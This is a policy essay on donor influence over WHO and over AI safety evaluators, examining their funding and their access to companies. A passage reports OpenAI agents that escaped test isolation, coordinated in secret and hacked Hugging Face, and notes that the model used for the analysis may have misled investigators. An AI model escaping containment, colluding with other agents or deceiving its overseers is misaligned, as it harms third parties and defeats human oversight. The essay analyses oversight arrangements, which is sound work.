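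Donors can also withdraw before polio is eradicated. In March 2026 Britain announced that it would stop contributing to the initiative, according to Global Health NOW's *UK Cuts Imperil Polio Eradication* (2026). Countries that rely on polio workers for measles surveillance could lose some of that surveillance as a result.

### The defence of earmarked gifts

WHO says its collaboration with the Gates Foundation has saved millions of lives, and the polio programme has had strong results. Countries reported more than 350,000 cases a year during the 1980s and just under 300 in 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center, and the virus now circulates actively only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems’ resilience* reports that two of the three wild types of the virus no longer exist. WHO had far too little flexible money to pay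 for a campaign of this size. If the polio grants were money WHO would not otherwise have received, the realistic alternative was a smaller polio programme, not a larger diabetes programme.

Kennedy and Thakrar object that malaria and HIV do far more harm than polio but received much less of the foundation's money. On current cases alone, they are clearly right. At $1 billion a year, 300 cases work out at more than $3 million each. But most of the money goes on preventing cases that would return if vaccination and surveillance stopped, and every country has to guard against the virus as long as it survives anywhere. Eradication would permanently end most of that cost, and nothing comparable is in sight for heart disease. This justifies spending a lot on the last few cases, although the argument weakens with each year that eradication is delayed.

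WHO's own members set the goal of eradicating polio in a 1988 Assembly vote, twelve years before the Gates Foundation existed. The foundation chose this goal from the many that the Assembly had approved, and it funded that goal on a scale the others never received. A donor can therefore greatly influence an institution's agenda while funding only goals the institution has endorsed.

A spokesperson for the foundation told CIDRAP that governments bear the main responsibility for funding WHO, that the foundation provides a small share, and that it hopes this share will shrink. Many others, including critics of the foundation, agree that governments are mainly responsible. Kennedy and Thakrar say WHO became dependent because member states failed for four decades to raise their dues as its needs grew. Interviewees in *Private capital in a public field*, a study of foundations in German global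 health policy, described philanthropists as filling a gap that governments had left, though the study had only 11 participants. The foundation's share is small for WHO as a whole but not for polio, where it has recently supplied more than half of the funding.

Governments have their own reasons to prefer earmarked gifts. Interviews with 20 current and former WHO staff, which Iwunna and colleagues cite, suggested that donors like concrete results they can measure. A minister can tell voters how many children a vaccination grant reached, but would struggle to say what a rise in dues achieved. Earmarking also gives rich countries a kind of control they lack in the Assembly, where poorer countries have a majority. Each government may agree that WHO needs more flexible money and still see itself as better off earmarking its own gift and leaving others to pay for the rest.

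Such control is defensible, because taxpayers and donors may reasonably want to know what their money does, and an organisation free to spend as it likes can spend badly. But 1,300 separate agreements don't add up to a plan for world health, even though each made sense to the donor who signed it.

### After the American withdrawal

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. The US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its inability to show independence from the political influence of member states. The United States had provided about a fifth of WHO's operating budget, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. It had paid no dues for 2024 or 2025. WHO officials put the debt at $278 million, while Bloomberg Government's *US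 Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) gives a lower figure. WHO maintains that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays.

An institution that depends on one large contributor can therefore suffer badly when that contributor leaves, even if it was free to spend the money as it chose. WHO's dues are compulsory on paper, but WHO could not make its richest member pay them.

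WHO had already cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. News reports often compare the $4.2 billion with the $6.8 billion budget for 2024–25, which exaggerates the cut if the larger figure also includes polio and emergency work outside the base programmes. In May 2025 member states raised their dues by 20%, the second such rise in a plan to bring dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* reported that the increase should bring in another $90 million a year, and that WHO was still $1.7 billion short for 2026–27. WHO has also sought new donors through the WHO Foundation. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) treats the foundation's anonymous gifts as a transparency problem.

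Other governments seem unlikely to fill the gap. Germany was WHO's largest voluntary donor in 2020 and 2021, but *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the country's draft budget for 2027 cuts spending on global health and raises its WHO dues only slightly. *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* (Devex) reports that the foundation gave WHO $258.6 million that year, more than it gave any other recipient, and that the largest of the 38 grants was again for polio. The foundation's share of WHO's income could now rise even if its giving does not. For example, a donor that supplies 9.5% of a budget would supply almost 12% if another donor's 20% disappeared.

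In CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026), Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead WHO, says that countries should pay more and that WHO should reconsider its priorities instead of chasing replacement funding. Under the present system, a new director-general could freely redirect only dues and core gifts, which together made up about 16% of the money WHO received in 2020–21. They would need the donors' consent to redirect most of the rest.

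## To whom do large foundations answer?

An accountability gap exists when someone influences public decisions and the people affected can't demand reasons, correct the decisions or remove the person responsible. WHO's member states choose its director-general and can choose someone else next time. They have no such power over the Gates Foundation, which has recently supplied more than half of WHO's money for polio eradication.

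In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, which sets out the argument of his book *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich explains foundations' lack of accountability by comparing them with governments and companies. Voters can replace a government whose spending they dislike, and a company that loses its customers goes out of business. A foundation has no voters and nothing to sell, and the people who deal with it most closely usually want its money, so they have little reason to criticize it.

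| | Elected government | Company | US private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the people in charge? | Voters | Shareholders | Trustees, who may be the donor and the donor's family |
| Who can demand reasons? | Legislators, courts, the press | Shareholders, regulators | Tax and charity regulators, on a narrow range of matters |
| What can a dissatisfied member of the public do? | Vote for someone else | Buy from someone else | Complain |

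US law requires little of foundations beyond the 5% payout and a yearly tax form. They don't have to explain their strategy, evaluate their grants or publish any evaluations they make. Many large foundations volunteer this information, but Reich reports that fewer than one in ten foundations had a website.

Foundations hold themselves to their own measurements. *Epidemiological accountability* (Reubi, 2018) studies a campaign against smoking in poorer countries to which Michael Bloomberg gave almost $1 billion and the Gates Foundation $125 million. Grantees wrote monthly and quarterly reports and took phone calls from their funders up to twice a week. The campaign also tracked smoking rates so the donors could learn whether their money was working. These checks made grantees answer to donors but gave people in the countries concerned no say over the strategy, which the two foundations' experts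 decided.

*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a foundation insider's reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues that his view of accountability is too formal. It describes accountability as vulnerability to other people's opinions and potential control, and says foundations worry a good deal about their reputations, hostile legislators and the tax authority. It argues that the real problem is wealth, because rich individuals can influence policy with fewer disclosure duties and lobbying limits than foundations have.

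This is a fair point, and it applies especially to the new AI money, much of which will go through donor-advised funds and private companies. Concern for their reputation can also influence donors, and it was part of the reason Dustin Moskovitz stopped funding work on shrimp welfare. But this pressure comes from people whose opinion the donor cares about, who may not be the people the decision affects.

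A foundation can lack accountability without having a conflict of interest. One can ask who could overrule Bill Gates on polio vaccination without supposing that he profits from it. The two problems can also occur together. Reubi cites critics who suggested a link between the Gates Foundation's neglect of chronic disease and its large investment in Coca-Cola. That suggestion concerns a financial motive, so finding out that nobody can remove the trustees would neither prove nor disprove it.

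### The Gates Foundation's network in Europe

*The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025) examines how the foundation builds support in Britain, Germany and France, whose aid budgets it hopes to influence. The study draws on the foundation's public grants database, lobbying registers and records of ministers' meetings.

Between 2007 and 2024 the foundation made 261 policy and advocacy grants to 114 organisations in these countries. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues put the total at over $400 million, although their figures for each country ($267 million for Britain, $81 million for Germany and $33 million for France) add up to $381 million. Either total is about 8% of what the foundation has given to organisations there. Most of the rest went to research, aid agencies and development projects.

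In each country one charity received larger and longer advocacy grants than the others:

| Country | Main advocacy grantee | Advocacy money from Gates | How much it depends on Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Save the Children | $59 million since 2011 | About a third of its advocacy division's budget |
| Germany | DSW, which works on reproductive health | $46 million since 2009 | Over a quarter of its whole budget in 2021 |
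| France | Focus 2030, which promotes the UN's development goals | At least $1 million a year since 2018 | Over 90% of its whole budget |

Focus 2030 started in 2017 with an $833,000 grant from the Gates Foundation for its first four months. The head of the foundation's Berlin office sits on DSW's board of trustees. The foundation gave newspapers and broadcasters $35 million to report on development and global health, including $12 million for The Guardian. It gave the think tank ODI $12 million to find and publicise success stories in development. Foundation staff met British ministers or their most senior officials at least 37 times between 2020 and 2023, including eight meetings with the prime minister.

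This is good evidence that the foundation has access to governments and pays many of the organisations that might otherwise scrutinise it. That weakens the informal accountability that the Boston Review reply relies on, since a foundation's reputation depends partly on what newspapers, charities and think tanks say about it.

The Gates Foundation's grants to advocacy groups are only weak evidence that its money changed anyone's judgement. Most of the grants had broad purposes, such as increasing support for foreign aid, and Save the Children would presumably campaign for aid without the money. Focus 2030 is a clearer case of influence, because it might not exist without the foundation, but its staff may believe everything they argue for. Many of the governments that the foundation tries to influence have also cut their aid budgets sharply since 2023. Its advocacy may have had little effect,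 or the cuts might have been deeper without it.

De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues say their data can't show how far the foundation directs officials or grantees. They had no access to grant contracts or private conversations. Even a foundation's own archive may not show how much control it had. *The role of philanthropy in international relations* (Youde, 2018) describes a dispute over the Rockefeller Foundation's support for social science after the First World War. One scholar concluded that its money had made universities less able to criticise the existing order, while others who read its records found that it mostly left grantees alone.

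### Eleven interviews in Germany

The researchers behind *Private capital in a public field* asked people in German global health how they saw the influence of the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a large British foundation that funds medical research. They approached 29 people and interviewed 11 in the summer of 2025: three academics, and two people each from government, civil society, the private sector and the foundations themselves. From these interviews they identified four roles that foundations play:

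- **Strategic funding:** they spread grants across charities, research institutes, UN agencies and companies in a way that builds a network around their priorities.
- **Thematic prioritisation:** they concentrate on certain diseases and on technical remedies whose results they can measure.
- **Knowledge brokerage:** they pay for research and statistics that shape how others see a problem.
- **Convening:** they bring politicians, officials, researchers and companies together, helped by Bill Gates's fame.

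Interviewees disagreed about whether this was good for Germany. Someone from a foundation thought the government would have been less committed to global health if foundations hadn't kept pressing it. An academic complained of a "homogenisation of thinking" that had crowded out other voices. Both could be describing the same persistence but judging its result differently. Interviewees also disagreed about the demand for measurable outcomes, which some saw as professional discipline and others as a bias against slow reforms of health systems.

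They also differed on who was responsible. A government official described a "self-sustaining industry" in which the Gates Foundation gives money to the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Global Fund then funds charities, which lobby governments for more money. But a foundation employee said that Gates had opened most of its recent offices because the host governments asked for them. Someone from civil society thought the better question was why the world needed a Gates Foundation at all, when governments could tax private fortunes and spend the money themselves.

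The study documents no case in which an organisation dropped a particular criticism. The closest it comes is a private-sector interviewee's remark about the prospect of telling 20 staff that they would lose their jobs without Gates money: "You take the money and you swallow critique". This is a believable account of the pressure on a manager, but the choice it describes is hypothetical.

Several people refused to take part in the study because they feared being recognised or harming their careers. The researchers approached nine officials and nine foundation staff, but only two from each group agreed to an interview. The refusals suggest that people feel unable to speak freely about foundations, though nobody knows whether those who refused had worse things to say. The study began as a master's thesis and reports only perceptions, so it is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than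 for estimating how often funding changes what people say.

### A malaria decision with one donor at every stage

A foundation's influence on a decision is easiest to see in malaria policy, where researchers can compare what the donor's grantees wanted with what WHO's experts recommended. For *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018) interviewed 29 people from the Gates Foundation, the research teams, WHO and its expert committees.

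The first treatment they studied gives infants a dose of an antimalarial drug at their routine vaccination visits, whether or not they are ill. In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that it cut malaria episodes by 59%. Two years later the treatment's supporters formed a research consortium with Gates money and promised enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005. WHO's malaria department then set up an office to prepare the consortium's evidence for review, which made the department both a partner in the project and its judge.

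The review did not go to plan:

1. In October 2006 a WHO expert group recommended that countries use the treatment, with close monitoring.
2. Early in 2007 newly released trials reported severe adverse reactions. WHO cancelled the last stage of its review.
3. In October 2007 the expert group withdrew its recommendation and asked to wait for more data.
4. In July 2008 the Institute of Medicine, which the Gates Foundation had commissioned to get the process moving, judged the treatment "worthy of further investment".
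5. In April 2009 the WHO group finally endorsed it.

The Gates Foundation paid for the consortium, pressed for a decision and brought in a second opinion, but still waited two and a half years after the first recommendation. Interviewees doubted that the second opinion had made any difference to WHO. The pressure may even have backfired, because some people came to see the researchers as lobbyists and wondered whether they had looked hard enough for side effects.

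The second treatment, which gives young children monthly doses during the malaria season, seems more troubling at first. It won a WHO recommendation easily in March 2012. The Gates Foundation had funded many of the trials and had also made the grant that led to WHO's new Malaria Policy Advisory Committee, which reviewed the treatment just before the recommendation. A donor that pays for both the research and the creation of the panel that judges it has obvious opportunities to influence the result.

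But the older expert group, which had held up the infant treatment, unanimously approved the seasonal treatment in May 2011. *Strengthening the policy setting process for global malaria control and elimination* (D'Souza and Newman, 2012) reports that the new committee didn't meet until January 2012. The evidence for the seasonal treatment was also stronger. Across all the trials, it prevented about 75% of cases, compared with 30% for the infant treatment, and the results were more consistent. These facts are enough to explain the easy approval, even if the donor had no influence.

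The membership list in *Malaria policy advisory committee to the WHO* (Abdulla, Alonso and colleagues) shows that by March 2014 the committee included co-authors of the original trials of both treatments. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know a drug best have often tested it. Bianca D'Souza, who wrote the 2018 study with Justin Parkhurst, had earlier co-written WHO's announcement of the committee and worked in its secretariat. The study's praise for the new committee therefore comes partly from someone who helped to run it, although the delays to the infant treatment are documented.

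The case is good evidence that experts can resist a dominant donor, at least when they have trial results to point to. But it can't show which treatments the experts never got to consider. D'Souza and Parkhurst say the foundation funds or influences almost everything in malaria control, so a treatment that didn't interest it might never have had a trial.

### Reich's case for public approval

Reich and Alexander Berger have argued for about 15 years over whether this kind of influence is legitimate, most recently in a July 2026 debate in Asterisk. Both have ties to Coefficient Giving, which Berger runs. Reich was on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it spun off the organisation that became Coefficient.

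Reich defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence", and says that power in a democracy deserves scrutiny even when the person who holds it is generous. In the debate, he gave the example of Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but can't impose them on a school system.

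Taxpayers also cover part of the cost. Under the 2017 rules that Reich uses in his essay, a $1,000 gift cost a donor in the top tax bracket only $610, while someone in the 15% bracket paid $850 and most people got no deduction. Berger agrees that the subsidy favours the rich. He also criticises the rule that lets donors avoid tax on the gain when they give away shares that have risen in value, as Anthropic's early employees can. If the public pays for part of a gift, it has a stronger claim to an explanation. But Reich thinks large donors would need to justify their influence even without the subsidies.

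Reich defends foundations by treating their lack of accountability as an advantage. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, so both avoid experiments that may fail or take decades. A foundation faces neither pressure and can run them. When an experiment works, the foundation should offer it to the public, and a legislature or local government can decide whether to take it over. Reich calls this an "audition" for legitimacy. His model is Andrew Carnegie, who helped to build more than 1,500 public libraries on condition that towns contributed each year to their upkeep. The towns later took on the full cost because their residents wanted the libraries.

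Reich offers this as a standard and doubts that many foundations meet it. The standard wouldn't justify foundations that last forever, so he suggests a limit of 100 years. He would also require a minimum size of perhaps $10 million or $50 million, because a small family foundation can't do serious experiments.

Some AI safety work fits this standard well. National institutes have adopted tests of dangerous abilities that Coefficient paid for, which is somewhat like a town taking over a library. But using a free test commits a government to very little, and donors still pay most of the people who design the tests.

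Other parts of the field fit Reich's argument less well. He values foundations for their patience, but many AI donors expect the technology to transform the world within ten or twenty years and want governments to act soon. They may be asking for approval before the experiment has produced a result. Reich also expects many foundations to try different approaches, but one couple has paid for much of the work on AI safety, and many of the new donors own shares in the same company.

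The people who judge a foundation's ideas also need to be able to reject them for good reasons. WHO's experts could point to adverse reactions in a trial. A legislator who hears from researchers that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe has no comparable evidence to check, and may turn for advice to a think tank funded by the same donor.

Advocacy poses the greatest difficulty. Reich told the Asterisk audience that the more a philanthropist tries to change public policy, the greater the danger of becoming a "plutocratic force". He still allows such work if a democratic body makes the final decision. By contrast, Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, another reply to him, treats campaigning for policy change as a major way for citizens to use their rights of free speech and assembly. That is a good reason to let donors fund campaigns, but the argument is strongest when people who disagree with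 them can also find money.

### Berger's case for private conscience

As a student, Berger met the philosopher Peter Singer and asked a different question: what did he personally owe to other people? He then worked at GiveWell, advising people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's giving as broadly similar to theirs, because both are trying to act on their idea of a good world. He thinks that requiring a public justification for all giving leaves too little room for individual freedom.

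He also argues that philanthropy can serve those whom markets neglect and whom even a perfectly functioning American democracy might ignore. Children who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, and their families have too little money to interest drug companies. Farm animals can't vote either, and people who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote there.

Reich accepts that donors want to express their moral views, but asks why that should entitle them to tax subsidies and protection from scrutiny. He concedes more on global giving, because his theory assumes a democratic state that can approve or reject the donor's idea, and the world as a whole has no such state. He calls humanitarian philanthropy a worthy second best where politics has failed, though he thinks lasting solutions still need the country's own government.

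Berger's point about neglect applies in part to AI safety. Most people whom American AI companies could harm live abroad, and future generations can't vote. Markets also tend to underinvest in safety, because a company that delays a model to test it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. But if the danger is a catastrophe within ten years, the victims would include American voters. If those voters pay little attention to the danger, they may be badly informed or may disagree with the donors. In either case, they differ from the child who needs a vaccine because donors can try to persuade them.

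The people Berger wants to help often can't correct a donor who misjudges their interests. Parents can refuse a malaria vaccine, and researchers can count how many children survive, but neither check exists for future people. Their neglect is a good reason to spend money on their behalf, but it doesn't make donors any more accountable to them.

The comparison with small donors also fails when a gift is large enough to matter to the recipient's survival. The safety grader's staff in the Alder example can ignore the opinions of someone who sends $100, but they would find it much harder to ignore Alder, which pays 60% of their budget. The small donor is also unlikely to own $1.6 billion of shares in a company that the grader examines. Outsiders can assume that someone who pays for malaria vaccines is acting on conscience, because the donor has no obvious way to profit. They can't be as confident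 about someone who uses AI equity to fund a group that helps write the rules for AI.

Reich's remedy doesn't fully deal with that problem either. In *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, O'Connor separates the complaint that foundations are undemocratic from the complaint that they avoid solutions that would threaten the source of their wealth. Approval by a legislature addresses the first complaint but is a poor answer to the second, because lawmakers can choose only among the proposals that reach them. If donors with AI shares had paid to develop voluntary standards and nobody had paid to work out a licensing law, a freely elected legislature might approve the standards without seeing a serious alternative.

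## Can an AI evaluator be independent of the fortunes that fund it?

Lawmakers who want to know how dangerous an AI model is usually have to rely on someone else's tests. Donors with AI shares pay for some of this testing, much as the fictional Alder Foundation pays for its safety grades. The four questions about Alder's grader also apply to real evaluators: who relies on the judgement, how large the competing interest is, how much discretion the staff have, and who could detect a biased result.

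Three evaluators are useful to compare because they depend on others in different ways. SaferAI rates companies' safety policies. Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that may work against their developers. METR tests the abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and whether their developers could lose control of them.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI is the closest of the three to Alder's grader. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method. The article adds that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

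Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings. In one edition, according to a TIME article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic's score has fallen from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of about 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but the scores it gives show only two.

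SaferAI is small enough for one donor to matter a great deal. A grantmaker on the funding platform Manifund wanted to cover at least the next $300,000 of SaferAI's funding gap. Tallinn could give or withhold that amount with little effect on his own finances.

The staff also have plenty of discretion. They score twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. If all the criteria counted equally, raising a company from zero to full marks on two of them would add three percentage points to its score, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Slightly generous marks on a dozen borderline criteria could have the same effect without anyone falsifying anything.

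Favouritism would be easier to detect here than in Alder's grades. SaferAI publishes its method and scores policies that the companies have published, so a sceptic with no tie to Tallinn could score the same documents again. Until someone does, Anthropic's first place fits equally well with it having the best of a weak set of policies and with the raters being a little lenient towards it. The downgrades show that an investor's money doesn't stop his company's score from falling, but they are weaker evidence about the ranking, which didn't change.

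### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to study what the agents had done. TNW calls their study the closest thing to an independent audit of the incident, and many people therefore had reason to rely on it.

Redwood could take part because one funder, Coefficient Giving, had awarded it $36,566,000 in November 2025. Alexander Berger told Smith that such infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* lists earlier Coefficient grants of $9.4 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. Redwood's reported revenue collapsed in 2024, but the 2025 grant was larger than those three together, which suggests that 2024 was a gap between grants and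 that Coefficient had not lost faith in the group.

A grant of this size can make a recipient bolder as well as more dependent. At Redwood's 2024 rate of spending, $36.6 million would last more than twelve years. If Coefficient paid most of it up front, Redwood could displease its funder and still pay its staff for a long time. It would have much less freedom if the money came in yearly instalments.

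METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models. They used about $400,000 worth, because the records included more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read. They therefore had to analyse the attack with one of the models that had taken part in it, and they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out the possibility that it had misled them.

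The investigators decided which findings to emphasise, but only within a limited scope. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered what the agents did, how they cooperated and what reasoning led them to join the attack. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. The investigators could therefore answer all seven questions honestly without addressing the ones a regulator might care about most.

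OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed the team to quote thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report it received. The team also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. Hugging Face could dispute the account of what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI has the records needed to check most of the rest.

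The published findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI invited the team back twice after it pointed out gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to roughly 1,300. OpenAI probably wouldn't have done that if it were trying to hide what had happened.

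Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Redwood through Coefficient, has a financial tie to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. If that tie had any effect, it would probably have made Redwood harsher towards OpenAI, although a scandal can also lower the value of every AI company. The pressure towards leniency came from concern about outsiders' future access to companies. The investigators wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from letting outsiders study serious incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

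### Does METR depend on Anthropic's shares?

METR has stricter funding rules than many other groups in the field. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. Its other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the British government's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

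METR has also tightened its rules. In an earlier forum post about fundraising, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. This presumably also stops an employee from recommending a gift through a donor-advised fund. It doesn't seem to cover a former employee who still owns shares, an outside investor, or an employee who pays into a pooled fund that later chooses METR.

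Critics say METR depends on Anthropic anyway. In a September post on X, Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for Congress to investigate. He argues that METR can't risk harming a company whose shares support its funders. His argument has five steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Link | What is on record |
|---|---|
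| Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to his charity | Press reports say so, and put the value at about $500 million |
| The shares are now worth over $7.7 billion and are most of what Good Ventures owns | No available tax filing is recent enough to confirm this |
| Good Ventures pays for METR | There is an old grant to METR's former parent; METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient as a current donor |
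| METR's other funders need Anthropic to prosper | Partly true of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund; implausible for Pew, Packard or the British government |
| METR softens its findings to protect the shares | Bass offers no example, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic |

The $7.7 billion figure is possible. It requires Anthropic's valuation to have risen about fifteenfold, which would fit a rise from about $60 billion when Moskovitz gave the shares away to $900 billion by May 2026. It also assumes no share sales or dilution.

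The third link is the weakest part of the claim. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a $1.25 million grant that Coefficient, under its old name, recommended in November 2022. METR was then part of that centre and later became a separate nonprofit. The grant covered two years, so it can't be what keeps METR running in 2026.

METR could disclose more about its funding. It thanks "many others" besides the donors it names and gives no amounts, so outsiders can't work out how much of its budget comes through Tallinn's fund. By contrast, *Funders*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the date and size of every gift of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Epoch probably depends on Moskovitz's fortune far more than METR does, but readers can see that for themselves, while they have to trust METR's description of its own independence.

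So "payroll" is wrong, and the indirect dependence Bass describes is slight. A weaker version of his claim is harder to dismiss. Some of METR's supporters have a financial interest in Anthropic, and if the donations expected from Anthropic's founders and staff come to dominate the field, the pooled funds that METR accepts may hold more and more of that money.

### Access dependence

An evaluator whose funding poses no conflict of interest still needs a company's permission to examine models and records that the public can't see, and this dependence creates a separate conflict. As *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out, METR has acknowledged that companies have no legal duty to give outside organisations access.

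The best evidence of its effects comes from METR. Between February and March 2026 it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a note describes concessions it made to keep good relations with the companies:

- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
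- METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Some of these choices are ordinary good practice, since a careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, whoever they concern. But METR gives its relations with companies as a reason for them, and because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell how much was left out. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results were bad, the published report could have looked the same.

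A donor who owns Anthropic shares gives an evaluator a reason to favour Anthropic, perhaps at its rivals' expense, whereas the need for access gives it a reason to go easy on every company it hopes to examine. SaferAI takes money from an Anthropic investor but works from published policies, so it can rank companies openly and call all of them weak. METR's funding has fewer conflicts of interest, yet METR avoided ranking the companies.

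It can also be harder to recognise in oneself, because the interest is partly the evaluator's own mission. Suppose a blunt paragraph would raise the chance of losing a company's cooperation by five percentage points, and the evaluator hopes to assess that company ten more times. On average, including the paragraph would lose the evaluator half an assessment. Someone who cares only about informing the public might reasonably cut it. The same reasoning applies to the next blunt paragraph, and readers never learn how many were cut.

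Free use of models also benefits an evaluator materially. Barnes listed it among METR's "conflicting incentives", noting that several companies provided it for general research even when METR wasn't evaluating them. It is less tempting than cash because staff can't spend it on themselves. But the Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of model access in six days, and a nonprofit that had to buy that much would do fewer investigations.

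This counts as a real conflict by Bero and Grundy's rules of thumb, because it pushes judgement in a consistent direction and could in principle be removed. Giving evaluators a legal right of entry, for example, could remove it, but more or better donations wouldn't.

### The terms of embedded evaluation

Evaluators are now asking for deeper access, which would give them more to lose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with employee-level access. Apollo would benefit from this, but the incident supports its case, since no outsider was watching the test the agents were in.

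Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a version of this in autumn 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Company's power over reports | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
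| What evaluators can say about the limits | Can describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Who pays the evaluators | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; Apollo generally charges for its work |

Anthropic's terms are better for independence on almost every row. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but they get less access and more limited rights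 to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes. The work itself is limited in scope and time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months on whether models try to undermine their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's internal tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI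 to let them in.

Neither donations nor client fees make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no fee from either company, so its donors in effect subsidise the inspection of two very rich firms. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff who have a financial interest in them. If OpenAI is paying on those terms, Apollo has a direct and visible conflict of interest, while METR has a smaller, indirect one through its donors. An evaluator that lives on fees worries less about what a philanthropist thinks and more about whether the client will hire it again.

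Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This misses part of the problem, because an evaluator could meet the standard even if its main donor owns a large block of the company's shares. It's also debatable whether six people who use the company's laptops, offices and internal tools are operationally independent of it.

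Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Ending it publicly would be embarrassing, and more so now that the company has advertised the arrangement.

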